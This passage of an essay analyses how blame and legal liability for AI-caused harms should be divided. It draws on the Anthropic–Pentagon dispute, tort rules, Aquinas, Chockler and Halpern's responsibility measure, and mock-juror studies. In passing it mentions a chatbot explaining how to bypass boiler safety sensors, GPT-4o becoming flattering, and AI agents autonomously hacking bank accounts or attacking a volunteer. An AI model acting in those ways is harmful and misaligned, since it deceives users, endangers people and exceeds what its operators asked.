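Soldiers also have to know that their equipment will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential technology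 reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court had similar concerns in April, when it refused to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

These are good reasons to buy from another company, and Lin agreed that the Department was free to do so. They are much weaker reasons for forbidding every military contractor to deal with Anthropic. Commanders can plan around a limit written into a contract, as they plan around an aircraft's range, so it is less dangerous than a veto by telephone. Even if elected officials should decide which weapons the country uses, that would not oblige every company to help make them.

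Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. *Conscientious Objection and Anthropic* (2026) compares the company to a conscientious objector and suggests that religious-freedom law may protect it. The comparison fits the theologians better than it fits Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which is mainly about reliability. A conscript who objects that his rifle is unreliable is not a conscientious objector, though he may refuse in good conscience to fire it near a crowd.

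Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. Under the doctrine, a supplier that signs because refusal could ruin it has a better excuse than one that signs for the money, though the threatened loss must still be serious enough to outweigh the danger to the people the weapon might kill. If the supplier trains a model specially for a use it believes is wrong, its help is formal cooperation, and the threat no longer excuses it.

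## Whether responsibility divides into shares that add up to a whole

A jury dividing fault has to treat it as shares of a fixed total. The Florida jury that put 67% on the driver had only 33% left for Tesla, and if it had also blamed the road's designers, the driver's or Tesla's share would have had to shrink. By the same reasoning, if a rival would have supplied the Pentagon anyway, it might seem that Anthropic would have been only partly responsible for what its model did there.

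Blame does not obviously divide into shares in the same way. Suppose two managers at the boiler company each read the logs, saw the chatbot explaining how to bypass sensors, and could have switched it off. If one had been on holiday, the other would be fully to blame. It would be strange if each became half as guilty because the other had been just as negligent. The lodger's hospital bill is different because it is a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays reduces what the others owe.

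### Who bears a bankrupt company's share

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full compensation from any one liable party. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each party pays only its own percentage. The choice matters most when a liable party cannot pay.

Suppose the lodger's loss is $100,000 and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the boiler company, 20% to the developer and 10% to the customer. The boiler company goes bankrupt and pays nothing.

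| Rule | Developer pays | Customer pays | Lodger receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the developer covering the missing share | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the missing share divided in proportion to fault | $66,667 | $33,333 | $100,000 |

In the last two rows, the lodger can recover all the damages from the developer, which then reclaims what it can from the customer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that American courts and statutes that reallocate an unpaid share usually do so in proportion to fault. In one case, two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the cost.

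Defenders of several liability ask why a developer that was 20% at fault should pay 90% of the bill. Joint and several liability can even make a defendant with 1% of the fault pay almost everything. Its defenders reply that the developer's fault helped to cause the whole poisoning, not a fifth of it, and that somebody has to bear the missing $70,000. A party that was somewhat at fault seems a better choice than a lodger who did nothing wrong. This reply is weaker when the victim was careless too, perhaps more careless than the defendant who has to pay.

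Some American states compromise by making a defendant liable for all the damages only above a certain share of the fault, often 50% or 51%. A defendant's liability can then depend on how the court counts the parties. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares because employers answer for their employees, and the total of 64% put the employer past the state's 60% threshold.

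Legislators have taken different approaches to AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes the companies behind a defective product jointly and severally liable. A 2026 Colorado law covers discrimination claims over decisions, such as hiring, that automated systems materially influence. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### Aquinas's order of payment

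Aquinas considered a similar problem in *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken*. One objection is that the victim of a theft would profit if everyone who helped the thief had to repay him. Aquinas answers that once one of them has repaid the victim, the others no longer owe the victim anything. He holds that the person who commanded the theft is bound first, then the person who carried it out, and then the others. If a minor helper has already paid, the principals who took the goods must compensate that helper.

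The debt to the victim is therefore a single sum, but Aquinas does not divide guilt in the same way. Someone who commands a theft that never happens owes no restitution, because nobody has lost anything, although he wanted the theft as much as if it had happened. Flannery takes the order of payment to show that the commander is also guiltier than the one who obeys. This is plausible, since Aquinas calls the commander the chief mover, but the passage concerns only who must pay.

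For the Grok pictures, this order would put the user first, because he asked for the picture, and the company second, because its service made it. If the woman in the picture could not trace the user, she could claim everything from the company, which could then try to recover it from him.

Later moralists also sometimes held one helper responsible for the whole loss. Delany's early twentieth-century entry on accomplices in the *Catholic Encyclopedia* describes restitution *in solidum*, in which an accomplice owes the entire loss to the extent that the partners have not paid their shares. Manuals usually applied this to people who had planned the wrong together, and to anyone whose contribution was enough to cause the whole damage or was indispensable to it. Someone who had independently caused a separable part owed only that part.

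This is close to joint and several liability, but it protects minor helpers better, because Delany's accomplice has to pay for the others only when they do not pay. Under joint and several liability, an American victim can seek payment first from the richest defendant. With the boiler company bankrupt, the lodger would be just as well off under either rule.

The developer's conscience might still be clear, however. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Restitution*, a person owes restitution in conscience only for a voluntary act done with "at least some confused foreknowledge of its probable effects". Moralists called this theological fault. Someone who lacked that foreknowledge but fell short of the care the law requires was at juridical fault, and had a duty in conscience to pay only once a court ordered it. A developer that knew its model sometimes gave dangerous advice had this foreknowledge.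 One that had never considered the possibility would owe the lodger nothing in conscience until a court ordered payment, so the rule favors companies that avoid considering such risks.

The entry also distinguishes causes from occasions. When a celebrity visits a city and people are hurt in the crowd, the visit is only the occasion of the injuries, and the celebrity is not liable for them. The owner of the heating forum also seems to have provided only an occasion for the harm, because the owner had no part in the decision to put the forum's posts into a chatbot.

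### Measuring who was decisive

Computer science offers a more exact way to compare contributions. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that party did. A party that did not cause the outcome scores 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other people would have to change sides before any one supporter's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6.

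Suppose that in the boiler case the lodger would have been safe if the developer had filtered out the bypass trick, the company had forbidden the chatbot to discuss safety devices, or the customer had heeded the warning sticker. Each failure was then necessary for the harm and decisive without any other change, so each party scores 1 and the scores add up to 3.

Now suppose the model had learned the trick from the forum and the company had also uploaded an old service manual that described it. Either failure would have been enough to produce the answer. The developer's failure becomes decisive only if we suppose the company had not uploaded the manual, so k is 1 and the developer scores 1/2. The company scores 1/2 for uploading the manual, for the same reason. These scores happen to add up to 1, but the eleven voters' scores add up to 11/6, so there is no fixed total.

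Percentages of fault can mislead because a party with a 20% share may have been as necessary to the harm as a party with 70%. Under the measure, the two managers who read the logs would each score 1, because either could have prevented the accident by switching the chatbot off. It is awkward, though, that the developer's score falls from 1 to 1/2 merely because the boiler company also made a mistake. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that under American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility generally does not decrease because another also caused the injury.

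The score also depends on how we describe the events. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 if we may imagine that Billy throws and misses, but 1/2 if we rule that out because his aim is perfect. A supplier with a rival waiting to replace it is in Suzy's position. With nine equally willing rivals, it would score 1 if we may imagine that they all fail to replace it, and 1/10 if we may not. If 1/10 were the right measure of blame, each company could reduce its own by citing the others' willingness to replace it.

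Chockler and Halpern say that their measure leaves out intentions and alternative courses of action, both of which matter morally, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. In one of their examples, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another leaves 100. They give each person 1/2 and suggest weighting the scores by pounds. By their own definition, however, both should score 1, with or without weighting, because neither load would have broken the porch alone. Weighting would help if either load could break the porch alone, and the scores would then be 0.9 and 0.1.

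Their separate measure of blame takes account of what people know. It averages the degree of responsibility a party's act would have over the situations the party considers possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A lawyer can also ask what someone should have known, which would raise the degree of blame of a developer that had never tested its model.

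This averaging is useful when nobody can tell which victims a system harmed. In the invented hiring example, the employer interviewed 90 of 500 older applicants and would have interviewed 150 at the younger group's rate. If the software caused the gap, 60 of the 410 rejected applicants missed an interview because of it, so the chance that it harmed any particular one is about 15%. A court that required each applicant to prove that the software probably made the difference would have to reject all 410 claims, although 60 of them were valid. If the employer instead paid each applicant 15% of the value of an interview, it would pay about the right total, but the 60 would receive too little and everyone else too much. Similarly, Aquinas awards the candidate for the lost church post something, but less than the post was worth.

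### Harms with very many contributors

A volunteer in a ten-man firing squad could hardly excuse himself by saying that he was only a tenth to blame. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective act are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part changed the result. His example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference. If people answered only for harms that they could have prevented or had induced others to commit, every crew member could deny responsibility for the city's destruction.

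The same reasoning applies to a programmer who maintains the payment page of a website that digitally undresses people in photographs. The site would replace her within a week if she quit, but she has joined a common project and knows what it is for.

Most large economic harms arise without a common project. Millions of people buy, borrow and sell for their own reasons, and some of the combined effects are bad. In *The nature of material cooperation and moral complicity*, Barrera (2011) starts from material cooperation in judging people who inadvertently help others do wrong. But he thinks the traditional doctrine cannot explain why someone who contributes a tiny amount to a market harm is complicit in it, so he borrows Kutz's idea of "quasi-participatory" intent. People who trade in a market know roughly how it works and mean to profit from it and keep it going, which in his view makes them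 complicit in its harmful effects.

Barrera calls complicity "hard" when people could have avoided the harm, and hard complicity is always blameworthy. Complicity is "soft" when they could scarcely have avoided it, and then they are to blame only if they do nothing to relieve the damage. The relief each person owes may be as small as their contribution.

Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, argues that Barrera's account of agency is inconsistent and that the older doctrine works better. Some of Barrera's examples of material cooperation, such as unscrupulously selling weapons to an oppressive regime, are wrong in themselves and so cannot be material cooperation. And if knowing how markets work is enough to give people a share in the intention, then careful and reckless traders are equally responsible for the result.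 Farrell adds that the distinction between hard and soft complicity repeats the old requirement that a helper have a proportionate reason.

He offers a different explanation, based on Aquinas. People answer for the harms they can foresee and avoid. Someone who lights a candle to read by is not responsible for everything others later light from it, but he has to stop a person he sees about to light dynamite with it. Most buyers can foresee very little about the distant effects of a purchase.

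The objection about equal responsibility seems right. Farrell's claim that liability presupposes blame is less convincing. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia*, even an innocent person who discovers that he holds another's property must return it, and product liability often requires no fault.

AI training has its own harms of this kind. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too flattering in 2025, one cause was the weight it gave to users' thumbs-up ratings. No single rating mattered, and the users had no common project. On Barrera's account, each user would perhaps owe tiny amends, while on Farrell's they owe nothing because they could not foresee how OpenAI would use their ratings. Nearly all the responsibility lies with OpenAI because it decided how to use the ratings and could test the result, and adding up the users' shares would not have revealed this.

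### How people divide blame with a machine

Experiments show how far ordinary people think of responsibility in shares. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American adults to act as jurors. Each read two of four short cases in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

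Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so in 97 judgements, and in 71 of these (73%), at least part of the AI's share later went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

Three jurors in the manuscript case began with identical figures and then diverged. The last two columns apply their percentages to an invented loss of $100,000, assuming the deployer is solvent and the user is bankrupt.

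| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim collects, several liability | Victim collects, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| Juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Juror A treated the machine's fault as its deployer's. Juror B raised everyone's share in proportion, and Juror C moved blame towards the victim and the user. The 73% figure includes both B's and C's approaches as departures, which is right only if the deployer should take on all of the machine's fault. If raising everyone's share is acceptable, only the 26 of 95 judgements (27%) that shifted extra blame to the victim or the user are departures. The 27% figure is safer, since jurors may reasonably think that a user who relied on the machine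 should answer for part of what it did.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for deployers and users who handle generative AI carelessly. As the table shows, this would protect victims when a user is bankrupt, but it would not restore the money the victim lost when Juror C raised the victim's own share.

The jurors agreed much better about who was more at fault than about how large each party's share should be. The researchers used each juror's own answers to rank the parties by whether they had a duty and the ability to prevent the harm. Among parties who had contributed unintentionally, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties had identical profiles, their shares came within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. A verdict that gives the driver 67% of the fault and the other party 33% is therefore better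 evidence of whom the jury blamed more than of the exact ratio.

In the last stage, the jurors learned a liability rule and saw a calculator turn their percentages into dollars. Some rules had a threshold at which the dollar amounts changed abruptly. Only 10 of 258 judgements under such rules crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One juror raised a deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything, citing a company assurance that the case description never mentioned. The jurors read short texts online and did not deliberate, so a real jury might behave differently.

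*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants, about mistakes for which a team was jointly responsible in some unclear way. Participants gave the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves in the human's place. The proposed explanation is that people see an AI as constrained, so the human seems to have had more freedom. This is compatible with the mock jurors blaming the AI, since someone can give a machine a little blame and still blame its human partner more than if the teammate had been human. The finding also resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

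In one study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party, either a human or an AI, told the other to make money, and the other decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants assigned more blame and causal responsibility to the hacker, whether human or AI. Aquinas would have held the commander responsible first, but his commander orders the theft itself. An operator who tells an agent to improve scientific software, and finds that it has attacked a volunteer, has given an order more like the one in the experiment.
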